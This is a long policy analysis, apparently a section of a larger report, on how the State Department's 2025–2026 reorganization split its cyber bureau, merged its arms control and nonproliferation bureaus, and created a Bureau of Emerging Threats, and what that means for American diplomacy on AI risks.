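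Staff had known since late April that the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation would probably close, but three laid-off officials told FedScoop that the cuts at CDP and S/TECH went deeper than the department's earlier announcements had led them to expect. The department replied that it had tailored the layoffs to preserve core functions and was keeping "mission-critical" work and personnel elsewhere in the agency.

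The science adviser's office was already gone from the April chart. No headcount for it is available, but the budget table in the May notice suggests it may have had about five positions. The table lists a $1.06 million reduction for the office, and many of the table's smaller sums are multiples of about $212,000, apparently the department's annual cost for one position.

### The larger bureau that did not form

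The department's plan for CDP had some merit. The May notice gave the bureau the functions of S/TECH, the science cooperation office and the science adviser, with a new deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies in charge. The proposed organization chart included an Office of Emerging and Critical Technology Policy and an office for science and technology investment, innovation and cooperation.

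The plan would have given the envoy's AI work a bureau that Congress had written into law and a Senate-confirmed chief, both of which it had lacked since 2023. It would also have ended the overlap between CDP and S/TECH.

A former official told Nextgov/FCW that CDP could have become a larger bureau for science and technology and was due to receive AI specialists and quantum computing scientists with doctorates. The layoffs largely eliminated their offices before the transfer.

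The department had promised less than some of these accounts suggest. In a report attached to the May notice, it told Congress that CDP would receive the functions and "certain personnel" of S/TECH and the science adviser's office. It mentioned only functions for the science cooperation office. The budget table added $4.1 million to CDP, enough for about 19 positions at the apparent rate per position, so the department expected some people to move there.

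The two larger offices failed to transfer in different ways. S/TECH's specialists had reason to expect a place in CDP but lost their jobs. The department seems to have decided early not to keep most of the science cooperation staff. *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials told them in late April that their positions would probably end. One passage of the notice assigned their work to CDP, and another assigned it to other offices in the bureau for oceans, environment and science.

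The office negotiated and oversaw thousands of agreements on scientific collaboration, including those that give American researchers access to the CERN particle physics laboratory and the ITER fusion project. Some renew automatically, but the agreements with China and the European Union do not. Federal agencies must consult the State Department before making international agreements. Cole Donovan, who worked in the office for ten years, told McKenzie that the office reviewed almost all agreements touching on science. It would probably have reviewed a pact between two governments' science agencies to share AI test data.

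The office's best-known experts worked on quantum technology and biotechnology, so the department lost less AI knowledge from its closure than from S/TECH's. The greater loss for AI was probably practical experience in getting technical agencies and foreign governments to agree on a text.

Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked at S/TECH and was later detailed to the White House, saw the logic in a reorganization because some science and technology functions overlapped, but she objected to the result. The department laid off AI teams while the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, and she told FedScoop that carrying out such a policy takes "operational staff".

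### The dispute over split reporting lines

Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical". He objected most to separating the security division from the internet policy division, because the issues depend on each other. He told Cybersecurity Dive that putting the two divisions in separate, lower reporting chains was "a recipe for turf wars and uncoordinated and ineffective policy". Painter had done the job under a similarly scattered arrangement before CDP existed. He added that other governments and companies had praised CDP's "one-stop shop".

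The split complicates aid after a cyberattack. The people who coordinate CDP's rapid-response system for partner countries now work in ET, while those who manage the aid work in CDP, and the two bureaus report to different under secretaries. One of Cybersecurity Dive's sources was unsure whether the system would still be effective. Fick could once have settled a disagreement between the two groups himself, but now it would have to go to someone above both under secretaries.

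The same would apply if a partner government believed that an American company's AI agent had broken into its networks. Its diplomats might turn to ET about the intrusion and to CDP about the company and its technical standards. The split did remove one obstacle, because CDP's security diplomats now share a bureau with arms control staff who work on military AI and use similar methods.

The department's general reply was that it had found many offices to be outdated, duplicative or far from their original purpose. This fairly describes the overlap between CDP and S/TECH, and merging them was a reasonable response. It is a weak defense of splitting CDP, because the bureau was only three years old and the department had created it by merging teams whose work overlapped. But the department made the statement about the whole reorganization, not about CDP in particular.

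The department made a better case in its May report to Congress. The E family promotes American commercial interests, CDP promotes American technology and technical standards, and the department wanted the two to work together. The economic bureau had also handled telecommunications and internet policy before 2022, so moving the internet policy division to the E family returned that work to the part of the department that used to do it. This reasoning does not apply to the security division, which went elsewhere.

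The critics' evidence is also limited. Many of them were anonymous officials speaking within days of the layoffs, and some had just lost their jobs. One told Cybersecurity Dive that the work had "ground to a halt", but that was in July 2025 and may not have been true of the following year. The structure still worried some observers in March 2026, when a former cyber diplomat warned that ET might conflict with the existing arrangement, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.'s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure* (2026).

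### Whether the move fits the Cyber Diplomacy Act

The Cyber Diplomacy Act lets the secretary of state place CDP under an under secretary if Congress receives a report at least 15 days beforehand. The department sent the report with its 29 May notice, 33 days before the planned date of 1 July, so the move complies with the law on timing and on the choice of an under secretary.

The report's contents are less satisfactory. The department was asked how the change would help CDP do its job, and wrote that joining the E family would "elevate" the bureau's central functions, although the move put it one level lower. It wrote that it had sought views inside and outside the department, as required, but its examples were briefings for Congress and discussions with its own staff. It also said that Rubio, who was also serving as national security adviser, had "considered interagency equities", meaning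 other agencies' interests.

Rubio's second job gave him a good view of what other agencies wanted, but that is different from asking them, and the department did not name any agency that had given an opinion. The GAO had criticized Pompeo's earlier plan on the same point.

The department was more careful with some other offices whose reporting lines are set by law. Under the same notice, the ambassador for global health security kept a direct line to the secretary for statutory functions and reported to the E under secretary on daily business, while CDP kept no such line to the deputy secretary.

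Breaking up the bureau raises a harder legal problem than moving it. When Rubio announced the plan in April, Senator Angus King warned in a statement to Nextgov/FCW that pulling the bureau's portfolio apart to focus on economic issues would "contradict the clear statutory language" (*State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*). The Act still gives CDP's head duties that include responding to cyber incidents, but the staff who did that work now belong to ET.

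King was right that Congress intended to bring the subject together under one ambassador. His claim about the text is less certain, because the Act does not specify the bureau's internal structure. A secretary can probably move the divisions and leave the ambassador to coordinate with them. The department took roughly this position when it told Congress that CDP would work with the other offices under the direction of the E under secretary.

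The CyberScoop article noted that Rubio had voted for the Act as a senator, and suggested that Congress could provide a remedy. In the summer of 2025, House Foreign Affairs Committee staff were drafting provisions to strengthen CDP's mandate. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, planned to bring the wider bill to the House floor at the end of September, but a year later the bureau was still split up.

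### CDP in 2026

CDP had no Senate-confirmed leader for about 19 months. Fick left in January 2025, and Jennifer Bachus served as acting head until the department reassigned her in July. President Trump had chosen Adam Cassady for the job by 2 March 2026, the date of *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth on the Nomination of Adam Cassady* (Roth, 2026). Cassady was deputy head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

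The Senate confirmed Cassady in August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, in a package of about 70 nominees, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026), which described the limits of the job as "not entirely clear" under the new structure. The Record's *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* also reported that it was unclear how much influence Cassady would have.

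CDP was probably about half its former size or smaller when Cassady arrived, though the department does not appear to have published a staff figure for the bureau in 2026. Subtracting the security and digital freedom divisions and the layoffs from the bureau's 108 positions leaves about 55, before counting the strategy staff who moved and the people who left voluntarily. The budget suggests a lower figure of about 40 positions, which is what the bureau could fund after a planned net transfer of $15.4 million from the roughly $24 million that Love-Grayer said it had in 2024. Both estimates are for the summer of 2025, and the notice described the funding as "fluid".

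CDP's purpose had also narrowed. At his April hearing, Cassady told senators that the bureau works to secure supply chains, promote trusted technology, keep the internet open and make sure that international standards reflect democratic values and free enterprise (Cassady (2026), in *Statement of Adam Cassady*). He mentioned AI once, in a list of technologies that he said will shape productivity, military power and global standards. The dangers he described were insecure infrastructure, coercive suppliers and rules that disadvantage American companies.

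Fick had told the same committee in 2023 that mitigating AI's risks was part of his team's task. The omission from Cassady's opening statement does not prove much, since such statements are short, but his priorities match the department's May 2025 report, which described CDP's future in commercial terms. Cassady also declined to take a definite position on selling advanced chips to China.

### The "kill switch" talking points

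Over the summer of 2026 American diplomats had to explain a domestic decision about AI to allies. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release. On 12 June the administration barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, the American company Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic abruptly suspended access worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month.

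By then European lawmakers had renewed their calls for independence from American technology. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States held a "real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. The term here means the power to cut foreigners off from a service, not the ability to shut down a malfunctioning AI system, which the Political Declaration asked armed forces to build in.

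Rubio responded on 16 July with a cable to American diplomats, which Reuters obtained (*Rubio tells diplomats to push back on tech 'kill switch' talk*, The Jerusalem Post). The cable did not name Anthropic or mention the ban directly. In it, Rubio told diplomats to say that there was "no government 'magic button'" and that neither pausing "narrow uses" nor requiring a 30-day testing period amounted to a kill switch. This was inaccurate because the testing was voluntary under Trump's order, and the ban had led to a worldwide suspension of two leading models, not just a pause in narrow uses.

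Diplomats were also to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as limits on American companies' access to foreign markets or rules on where they store data. When governments wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning their own AI systems, diplomats were to promote American products as the best available and call building rivals from scratch a waste of time and money.

Promoting a country's companies is an ordinary job for its diplomats, so the department has good reason to do this work, but the work contributes little to AI risk reduction. The June episode did involve a risk measure, pre-release testing, which the G7 code of conduct encourages. American diplomats had spent 2023 asking other governments to support that code, and in July 2026 they had to reassure the same governments that testing did not threaten them.

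It is unclear whether a better-staffed CDP would have handled the episode better. The White House made the decision, and the suspension came too suddenly for much preparation. A bilateral team at its former strength would at least have had more people to call European ministries that week. It is unclear which office drafted the cable. When Reuters asked about it, the department pointed to an editorial in which Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who now oversees CDP, called attempts to replace American technology with home-grown AI "backward and counterproductive".

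## Merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus

The State Department merged its arms control bureau (ADS) with its nonproliferation bureau (ISN) in July 2025, the same month it broke up the cyber bureau. ADS had handled treaties, verification and military AI. ISN had worked to stop weapons and sensitive technology from spreading. The department called the new bureau Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) and planned to staff most of its offices from ISN. It moved the office that had covered military AI to a different bureau.

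### The name and the law behind it

Kimball reported that Rubio's chart of 22 April 2025 showed an "Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Stability" bureau, dropping "Deterrence" from the old title. The chart that the State Department (2025) dated 29 May also dropped "Stability", leaving "Arms Control and Nonproliferation" (ACN). Both words remain in the name of a planned ACN office, the Office of Strategic Stability and Extended Deterrence.

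The merger joined two bureaus with different legal standing. At a hearing six weeks before Rubio announced it, Representative Keith Self, who chaired the House subcommittee on Europe, pointed out that Congress had written only one post in either bureau into law, the assistant secretary for verification and compliance, created in 1999 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe*, 2025). ISN had no basis in statute. Yleem Poblete, who ran the arms control bureau in Trump's first term, said in a written statement to the same hearing that presidents still formally nominate its head for "Verification and Compliance", whatever name the bureau is using (Poblete, 2025).

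Because the department sought no new legislation, ACN presumably rests on that one post, even though most of its offices do nonproliferation work.

Self tried to fix this in September 2025 with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 5247* (2025). As introduced, it would write ACN into law with verification and compliance as its core functions, and would give AI and lethal autonomous systems to a separate assistant secretary for emerging threats. The bill also lists the bureaus' former names, so that references in older laws would apply to the right office. The list includes "Arms Control, Verification, and Stability", a name the bureau never had, and omits "Arms Control, Verification and Compliance", its name for 13 years.

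### From 21 offices to 13

The State Department's charts showed seven offices in ADS and 14 in ISN, and the department planned 13 for the merged bureau, ACN. Part of the reduction came from moving ISN's management office and the staff who dealt with Congress and the press into offices shared by the whole T family. Poblete had told the March hearing that the two bureaus could shrink to a total of five or six offices, less than half the number the department planned.

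The charts in the department's May notice list the old offices' six-digit codes under the new offices, so readers can trace the offices. Nine of ACN's 13 offices carry only ISN codes, two carry only ADS codes, and two carry both. The table shows where the plan sent the seven ADS offices.

| ADS office | Planned destination |
|---|---|
| Emerging Security Challenges, which covered military AI | ET, with some positions apparently going to ACN |
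| National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | The intelligence bureau |
| Verification, Planning, and Outreach | Divided between ACN and the T family's outreach office |
| Strategic Stability and Deterrence | ACN, Office of Strategic Stability and Extended Deterrence |
| Multilateral and Nuclear Affairs | ACN, divided between two offices |
| Regional Security Cooperation | ACN, Office of Conventional Arms Control |
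| Chemical and Biological Weapons Affairs | ACN, merged with ISN's biological policy staff |

Senior posts fell from nine to six. ADS had an assistant secretary and three deputies, and ISN had an assistant secretary and four deputies. ACN was to have one assistant secretary and five deputies. One of the five is responsible for arms control policy and verification, which is better than the 2005 merger, when no deputy was responsible for arms control.

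Staff numbers are harder to establish because the chart for ACN omits the position counts that the notice gives for some other bureaus, and the notice's staffing table covers only the T family as a whole. ADS had 138 positions in the 2024 budget request, including 39 in the risk reduction center and Emerging Security Challenges. If all 39 left ADS, roughly 99 remained to be merged, a loss of more than a quarter before any layoffs or resignations.

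ISN's size in 2025 is less certain. ISN and the verification bureau together had about 325 employees in 2010. If that total had held and ACN took an average share of the family's cuts, the new bureau began with between 200 and 300 people. This estimate relies on a 15-year-old figure, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

### Where the military AI work went

The department intended ET to take over military AI. In its notice, it moved the Office of Emerging Security Challenges to ET and said ET would have teams for lethal autonomous weapons and AI. However, the office's code also appears on ACN's chart, under strategic stability. The most likely explanation is that a few positions stayed in ACN, perhaps those for missile defense, which is closer to deterrence than to new technology.

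It is unclear how many of the office's staff moved to either place. The plan covered positions rather than the people who held them, and some of the AI specialists may have left the government in the cuts. But the division of subjects was settled by March 2026. DiNanno told senators that ET led the department's work on AI threats to national security. In his account of ACN, he mentioned AI only once, as a tool for enforcing the ban on biological weapons.

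The plan for the risk reduction center may matter as much for AI as the plan for the specialists, because the center is the department's closest existing model for a channel on AI incidents. The May notice moved it to the Bureau of Intelligence and Research and combined it with that bureau's watch office, which sends out alerts on breaking intelligence. Both units work around the clock, so combining them offered a real saving.

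One drawback is that a channel meant to reassure a rival government would belong to a bureau that analyzes that government for signs of trouble, while the arms control diplomats who know what the messages mean would work elsewhere. Another is that the combined office may be short of staff. The chart gives it 25 positions, only three more than the center had on its own, so either the chart left out the center's staff or the department planned to run both operations with far fewer people.

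### The case for one bureau

Schwartz and Wier made the best outside case for the merger in June 2025. They thought the line between the two bureaus was arbitrary and hard to explain to foreign diplomats, or even to other officials in the same administration. Both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs. Schwartz and Wier still worried about layoffs, and they acknowledged that earlier reorganizations had repeatedly disrupted the staff.

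The codes support them on this point. One of ACN's two mixed offices combines the two biological weapons staffs, and the other combines the staffs for multilateral nuclear work. A merger limited to these changes would have been hard to object to.

Schwartz and Wier also argued that having one assistant secretary instead of two would not hurt, because the real obstacles to arms control were in Moscow and Beijing. That argument is persuasive for nuclear treaties but less so for military AI, where more than 50 governments had already endorsed the Political Declaration and Washington itself stopped holding the meetings.

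DiNanno called the merger "long overdue" and said the two bureaus had often been "at odds with each other", but that their work was now integrated under Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw. He gave no example of a dispute in his statement. Both bureaus already reported to the T under secretary, who could settle their disputes, so the merger moved those decisions down one level. This should make the decisions faster, but the under secretary will hear about fewer of the disputes.

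Some of the quarrels between the two bureaus may have been useful. Poblete's first reaction to the idea of a merger was favorable, but at the March hearing she warned against combining negotiation and assistance with verification and compliance. Senator Lugar had made a similar objection in 2010. Poblete was thinking partly of civilian nuclear cooperation, where she wanted compliance experts involved from the start so that partners who cheated would face consequences. In ACN, the people who negotiate nuclear cooperation deals have the same boss as the people who judge whether other governments keep their nuclear promises. Yeaw will largely determine whether that helps the compliance experts or silences them.

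### The case against

Current and former officials told Kimball that the merger would probably reduce the government's capacity for arms control. They expected the under secretary to have less time for the subject, with five bureaus to supervise instead of three and one fewer assistant secretary to share the work. They also feared that cuts and retirements would remove the specialists senior officials rely on.

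Kimball had been blunter in April. In the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025), a letter to supporters that also asked for donations, he called the plan a "further downsizing" of the government's capacity to deal with the most dangerous weapons. He wrote it before the department had released any staffing figures for the bureaus. He hoped private organizations could preserve some of the expertise, and welcomed a new group of funders with $10.2 million to give away over two years. That is roughly a seventh of what ADS alone had been receiving each year. Private groups also cannot negotiate for the United States.

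At the March hearing, James O'Brien, a former assistant secretary for Europe, had warned that much of the expertise behind past arms control agreements was in ADS. If the department started firing people, he said, it would be unable to achieve the nuclear reductions Trump himself wanted. Representative William Keating, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the expertise of the bureaus' civil servants irreplaceable.

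Both the critics and the supporters could be right, because the critics were mostly predicting the effect of staff losses and the supporters were mostly defending the new office structure.

### What ACN has produced

In March 2026, about eight months after the merger, DiNanno gave senators the bureau's own account of its results, which was strongest on nuclear energy. ACN had brought into force one "123 agreement", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires such a deal before major American nuclear exports, and had finished negotiating five more. It had also signed five memorandums on nuclear cooperation and two intergovernmental agreements on civil nuclear power. DiNanno described these deals as both a safeguard, because partners accept American standards, and "lucrative" for American industry.

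The rest of the numbers concerned keeping technology away from rivals:

- Visa denials to protect sensitive technology more than doubled in 2025. Most of the people affected were Chinese nationals.
- ACN sent more than 100 formal diplomatic messages to stop shipments that could have helped hostile missile programs.
- It said it had kept hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from reaching adversaries.
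- It helped other governments set up screening of foreign investment.

The visa total covers all of 2025, so ISN did part of that work before the merger. The number of denials also doesn't show how many applicants posed a risk. But the list does show that the nonproliferation side could still work fairly quickly after the merger, which is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions.

Almost every item on the list that includes a number comes from ISN's old fields. For the subjects ACN inherited from ADS, DiNanno described efforts instead of results. He said the bureau was talking to other nuclear-armed states about stability, helping allies share more of the burden of deterrence, and trying to strengthen the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban. He also said there had been "significant progress" toward nuclear arms control with several countries, but named no agreement.

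Some of the technology that ACN protects is probably relevant to AI, and one of its offices, Countering Technological Competition, descends from the ISN office for protecting critical technology. But that work aims to deny rivals access to technology, and nothing on ACN's list involves reaching agreements with them on how to use AI safely.

### After New START

The expiry of New START in February 2026 removed the largest piece of treaty work that ACN might have inherited from ADS, but the practical loss was smaller than this suggests because inspections had stopped well before then.

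DiNanno did not regret the expiry of New START. He told senators that the treaty could not have been extended again, since the Biden administration had used the only extension in 2021. He also thought it was a bad deal because it did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or any of China's, and he argued that limiting the two largest arsenals had let China build up its own. He was right that the treaty did not allow another extension. But governments can observe limits without a treaty in force, and in September 2025 President Putin publicly offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did too.

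The expiry affects AI diplomacy indirectly, because the United States now has no nuclear treaty with Russia on which to train officials in verification. American officials learned this work by exchanging data, planning inspections and arguing with their Russian counterparts over what counted as a violation. Any future agreement on military AI that went beyond a promise would need officials with that kind of experience.

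DiNanno's standard for new agreements is also hard to apply to AI. He told senators that arms control must be verifiable and enforceable, or it offers only "the illusion of security". Neither the Political Declaration nor the November 2026 pledge by Trump and Xi on military AI would meet that standard.

### An AI system to enforce the biological weapons ban

ACN has one prominent AI project. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump called for stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed an AI system to verify compliance. DiNanno said in March that ACN was leading this work with other agencies, and that he wanted the system to exist "in the very near term".

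The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. When governments negotiated it, many thought such weapons had little military use, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union then signed the convention and secretly built a huge weapons program. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefense laboratories.

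Governments still exchange yearly reports on their laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, though they face no penalty if they don't. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States all have vetoes. The chemical weapons ban, by contrast, has a permanent organization with its own inspectors.

Biological weapons programs are also harder to inspect than chemical or nuclear ones. A laboratory can use the same equipment and the same microbe to make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer learns very little without knowing why it is there. The laboratory needs only a small amount of the microbe to start, because microbes multiply, and it can destroy the evidence quickly.

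DiNanno's statement on ACN did not describe a design, a budget or a date for the AI system. A plausible version would work roughly like this:

1. The system collects information from many sources, such as the yearly reports, scientific papers, satellite images, equipment sales and records of disease outbreaks.
2. It learns what ordinary vaccine plants and research laboratories look like in that information.
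3. It flags places that do not fit, for example a site that buys large fermenters but publishes nothing and sells nothing.
4. Human experts investigate the flagged sites and ask the government concerned to explain.

AI is well suited to the early steps because no team of analysts could read all of that material. It could also make better use of the reports governments already submit, many of which probably get little scrutiny.

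The main technical doubt concerns false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 10,000 laboratories and plants worth watching hide weapons work. A system that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent sites would produce about 109 alerts, of which 100 would be false. When cheating is rare, most alerts from even an accurate system are false. Training a system to recognize secret weapons programs is also difficult because investigators have uncovered so few of them. A government that knew which signs the system was designed to detect could also supply data that made its sites appear innocent.

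If American agencies build the system and run it partly on secret intelligence, Russia and China will reject its findings, and some friendlier governments may too. If an international body runs it, that body would need authority over an important use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's opposition to controlling AI through global bodies. The two are compatible if the body only uses AI and does not regulate it, but other governments would want a say in how the system works.

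Even a trusted AI system that identified a suspicious laboratory could not make a government admit inspectors, because the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect. DiNanno wants agreements that can be both verified and enforced, and AI can help only with verification.

It is unclear how far the project had progressed by late 2026. The department's structure may complicate it, because the May 2025 notice assigned "engineered bioweapons" to ET but left the convention with ACN. Schwartz and Wier had criticized much the same overlap between ADS and ISN.

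The project would use AI to enforce a treaty about something else, so it does little to reduce risks from AI itself. Biological weapons are a partial exception. Many researchers worry that AI models could help people design or produce dangerous microbes, and a stronger ban might discourage governments from trying. But the convention binds states, and a system that watches known laboratories and plants would be unlikely to notice a small group working with an AI model and rented equipment.

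## The Bureau of Emerging Threats

When the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, it planned to send the work on military AI to the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET). Secretary Rubio had announced ET in April 2025, but the department did not publicly explain its purpose until March 2026. ET now leads the department's work on AI as a threat to national security. Its mandate concerns the use of AI by hostile governments and terrorists, so it covers only part of AI risk reduction.

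### From the April chart to the March launch

ET first appeared on the State Department's *Proposed New Org Chart* (2025), headed by an assistant secretary. The department released little else about it. FedScoop asked that week what would happen to the science advisers and the cyber bureau (CDP), whose subjects were close to ET's, but the department declined to answer.

Two months later, Schwartz and Wier still found ET's role unclear. They liked the idea of handling the security side of AI, quantum computing and biotechnology under T, because T's other bureaus would have to take part anyway. They also expected ET to build on the Biden administration's technology envoy, which was only partly right. The department's May notice to Congress had assigned the envoy's functions to CDP and given ET the cyberspace security division and the arms control office that covered military AI.

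ET existed in some form well before its launch. DiNanno, the under secretary, listed it among the five bureaus of the T family as reorganized in July 2025. CDP's security staff were moving to it that summer. ET has its own line in the department's budget for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

The department formally notified Congress of ET's creation on Friday, 20 March 2026, 11 months after Rubio had promised the bureau. Officials then described it to reporters, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. The news agency JNS dated the department's announcement to a Monday, probably 23 March, the day before DiNanno testified about ET in the Senate. But ABA Banking Journal's *State Department launches bureau to tackle cybersecurity, AI risks* (2026) reported on 24 March that there had been no official announcement,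 only a page on the department's website.

It is unclear why Congress needed another notice, since the May 2025 notice had already covered ET. The launch came only a few days after the later notice, so if the usual 15-day waiting period applied, the department must have relied on the earlier one.

The war with Iran may explain the publicity. The United States and Israel had begun military action in late February, and the security company CrowdStrike saw more activity from pro-Iranian hackers afterward. Federal investigators were looking into an attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company. Officials named Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organizations as ET's main concerns. The department had planned the bureau long before the war, so the war cannot explain its creation.

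### The intelligence bureau stayed separate

Some early reports made ET sound much larger than it was. Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* reported, citing the Washington Post, that the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) had moved into ET, and its sister publication Nextgov/FCW made the same claim. INR belongs to the US intelligence community and runs the department's top-secret computer network.

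ET and INR remained separate bureaus, contrary to the reports. The April chart gives each its own box and assistant secretary, and the revised State Department chart of 29 May also shows them separately. Just Security's April list of the changes placed ET under T and mentioned no move for INR. In March 2026, DiNanno did not include INR among his five bureaus, and the department's latest budget request asks for separate funding for each.

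For fiscal year 2027 the department requested about $71 million for INR, most of it for secure networks, and $3.8 million for ET, not counting most salaries. If INR had been placed inside ET, ET would have had its own intelligence analysts. Instead, its Office of Threat Assessment presumably depends on INR and the intelligence agencies for much of its information. One advantage of the separation is that analysts can more easily report that a threat is minor if they do not work for the bureau whose job is to counter it.

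### Five offices, three named officials and a small budget

ET has five offices. The department has not published a detailed division of work, so the table matches the offices with the subjects in DiNanno's testimony. The last column is partly inference from the May 2025 plan.

| Office | Likely subjects | Where the work came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Disrupting hostile governments' cyber operations | CDP's cyberspace security division |
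| Critical Infrastructure Security | Undersea cables and pipelines | Unclear |
| Disruptive Technology | Misuse of AI and quantum computing | Probably the arms control bureau's Office of Emerging Security Challenges |
| Space Security | Chinese space facilities in other countries, weapons in space | Probably the same arms control office |
| Threat Assessment | Spotting new threats early | Apparently new |

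No office in the bureau works only on AI. In its May 2025 notice, the department promised ET teams for AI and for lethal autonomous weapons. These teams may exist inside the Office of Disruptive Technology, but the department has not said so.

Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads the bureau. She had recently been chargé d'affaires in Beijing, running the embassy while there was no ambassador. Her background suits a bureau concerned with China, and would also suit one that negotiated with it. JNS gave her title as Senior Bureau Official, but the 2025 charts call for an assistant secretary. JNS also named Jan Piechowski, who had worked on public diplomacy in the Western Hemisphere bureau, and Mary Bischoping as appointees.

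David Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, commented on the choice of leaders in Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. He predicted that experienced diplomats would at first produce sanctions and treaties rather than technical fixes. He advised companies to keep their existing contacts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps them defend their networks. The department had not explained how ET would work with CISA or the National Security Agency.

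The department also did not disclose ET's staffing or budget at the launch, Computer Weekly noted. It published some figures a month later in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, but these exclude most salaries, which the department pays from a central account.

| Operating funds, in millions of dollars | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control bureau (ADS) | 13.1 | – | – |
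| Nonproliferation bureau (ISN) | 16.9 | – | – |
| Merged bureau (ACN) | – | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| ET | – | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| CDP | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| T family's shared management office | – | 11.2 | 19.0 |

ET has the smallest operating budget of the four T bureaus in this part of the request. Its budget appears to fall by almost 11 percent in 2027, but the department attributes such decreases to a change in how it calculated the 2026 baseline, so the drop does not show that the department has lost interest. Some management costs moved to the shared office, so the fall from $30 million for ADS and ISN to about $18 million for ACN does not mean that the work lost two-fifths of its money.

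The shared office's request includes $7.8 million for more secure rooms where T's staff can handle top-secret material. That is about twice ET's entire operating request, and ET probably needs the rooms as much as any bureau.

ET's staff numbers remain unclear. The two units it was to receive had 54 positions before the reorganization, 37 from CDP and 17 from the arms control bureau. Some of the 17 seem to have gone to ACN, and the T family planned to reduce its staff by 22 percent, so ET probably began with around 40 people, or fewer if many posts were vacant. The 2027 request includes $9.2 million for 32 new civil service positions, which ET would share with the T front office, the political-military bureau and possibly others. The department did not give ET's share or say whether any of the new staff would be AI specialists.

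### What DiNanno told the Senate about AI

DiNanno described ET's remit as "unbounded in terms of domain", running from computing to the seabed and outer space. He went into most detail on space, cyberspace and undersea cables. On AI, he said that ET counters adversaries' malicious uses and, in one further sentence, that it leads the department in mitigating AI-related threats to national security. His two examples of this work were promoting American AI security as the "international gold standard" and imposing costs on adversaries who behave maliciously with AI systems.

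He did not explain how ET would impose costs, but cyber diplomacy offers a model. In 2022 the United States publicly blamed Iran for cyberattacks on the government of Albania. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cyber official, told Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor* (2022) that the move could help set a precedent for what governments may not do. A similar response to an AI-assisted attack would probably go like this:

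1. Intelligence agencies and private companies trace the attack to a government.
2. The department shares the evidence with allies and persuades some of them to join the accusation.
3. The United States names the government and adds a penalty, such as sanctions, visa bans or the expulsion of diplomats.
4. Other governments conclude that similar attacks would cost them more than they gained.

The last step is the uncertain one, and it depends on the attackers having had a choice. Penalties can discourage a government from using AI to break into a power company, but they do nothing to prevent an attack that no government decided on.

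The meaning of "American AI security" is less clear. If it means protecting advanced models and data centers from theft, persuading allies to adopt American practices would keep dangerous systems away from hostile governments and criminals. If it also means testing models for dangerous behavior before release, ET would help prevent accidents too. DiNanno's words could mean either, but the surrounding passages are all about adversaries.

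The table compares his account with some of the main risks that AI diplomacy might address.

| Risk | Does ET's stated mandate cover it? |
|---|---|
| A hostile government uses AI for cyberattacks or spying | Yes, this is the central case |
| Terrorists use AI to plan attacks or design weapons | Probably; officials named terrorist groups as a focus |
| A rival steals an advanced American model | Probably, under AI security |
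| A military AI system fails and kills civilians | Only if an adversary used it maliciously |
| One military mistakes another's AI error for an attack | No; DiNanno gave "unintentional escalation" to ACN, without mentioning AI |
| An AI system acts outside its developers' control | Not mentioned |
| An American AI system harms another country by accident | No |

A bureau of about 40 people cannot cover every risk, and the gaps would matter less if another office handled the rest. The arms control bureau covered several of them through the Political Declaration until that work stopped in 2025. ACN has the general task of reducing unintended escalation, but DiNanno did not say whether this includes AI accidents between militaries, and he named no other office responsible for them.

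ET's creation fits the administration's wider view of AI. On the day the department notified Congress, the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to pass "minimally burdensome" AI laws that would override stricter state ones, and not to create a new federal AI regulator. ET and the framework make much more sense if the main danger comes from enemies who use AI than if some of it comes from the technology itself.

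### Countering adversaries and reducing shared risks

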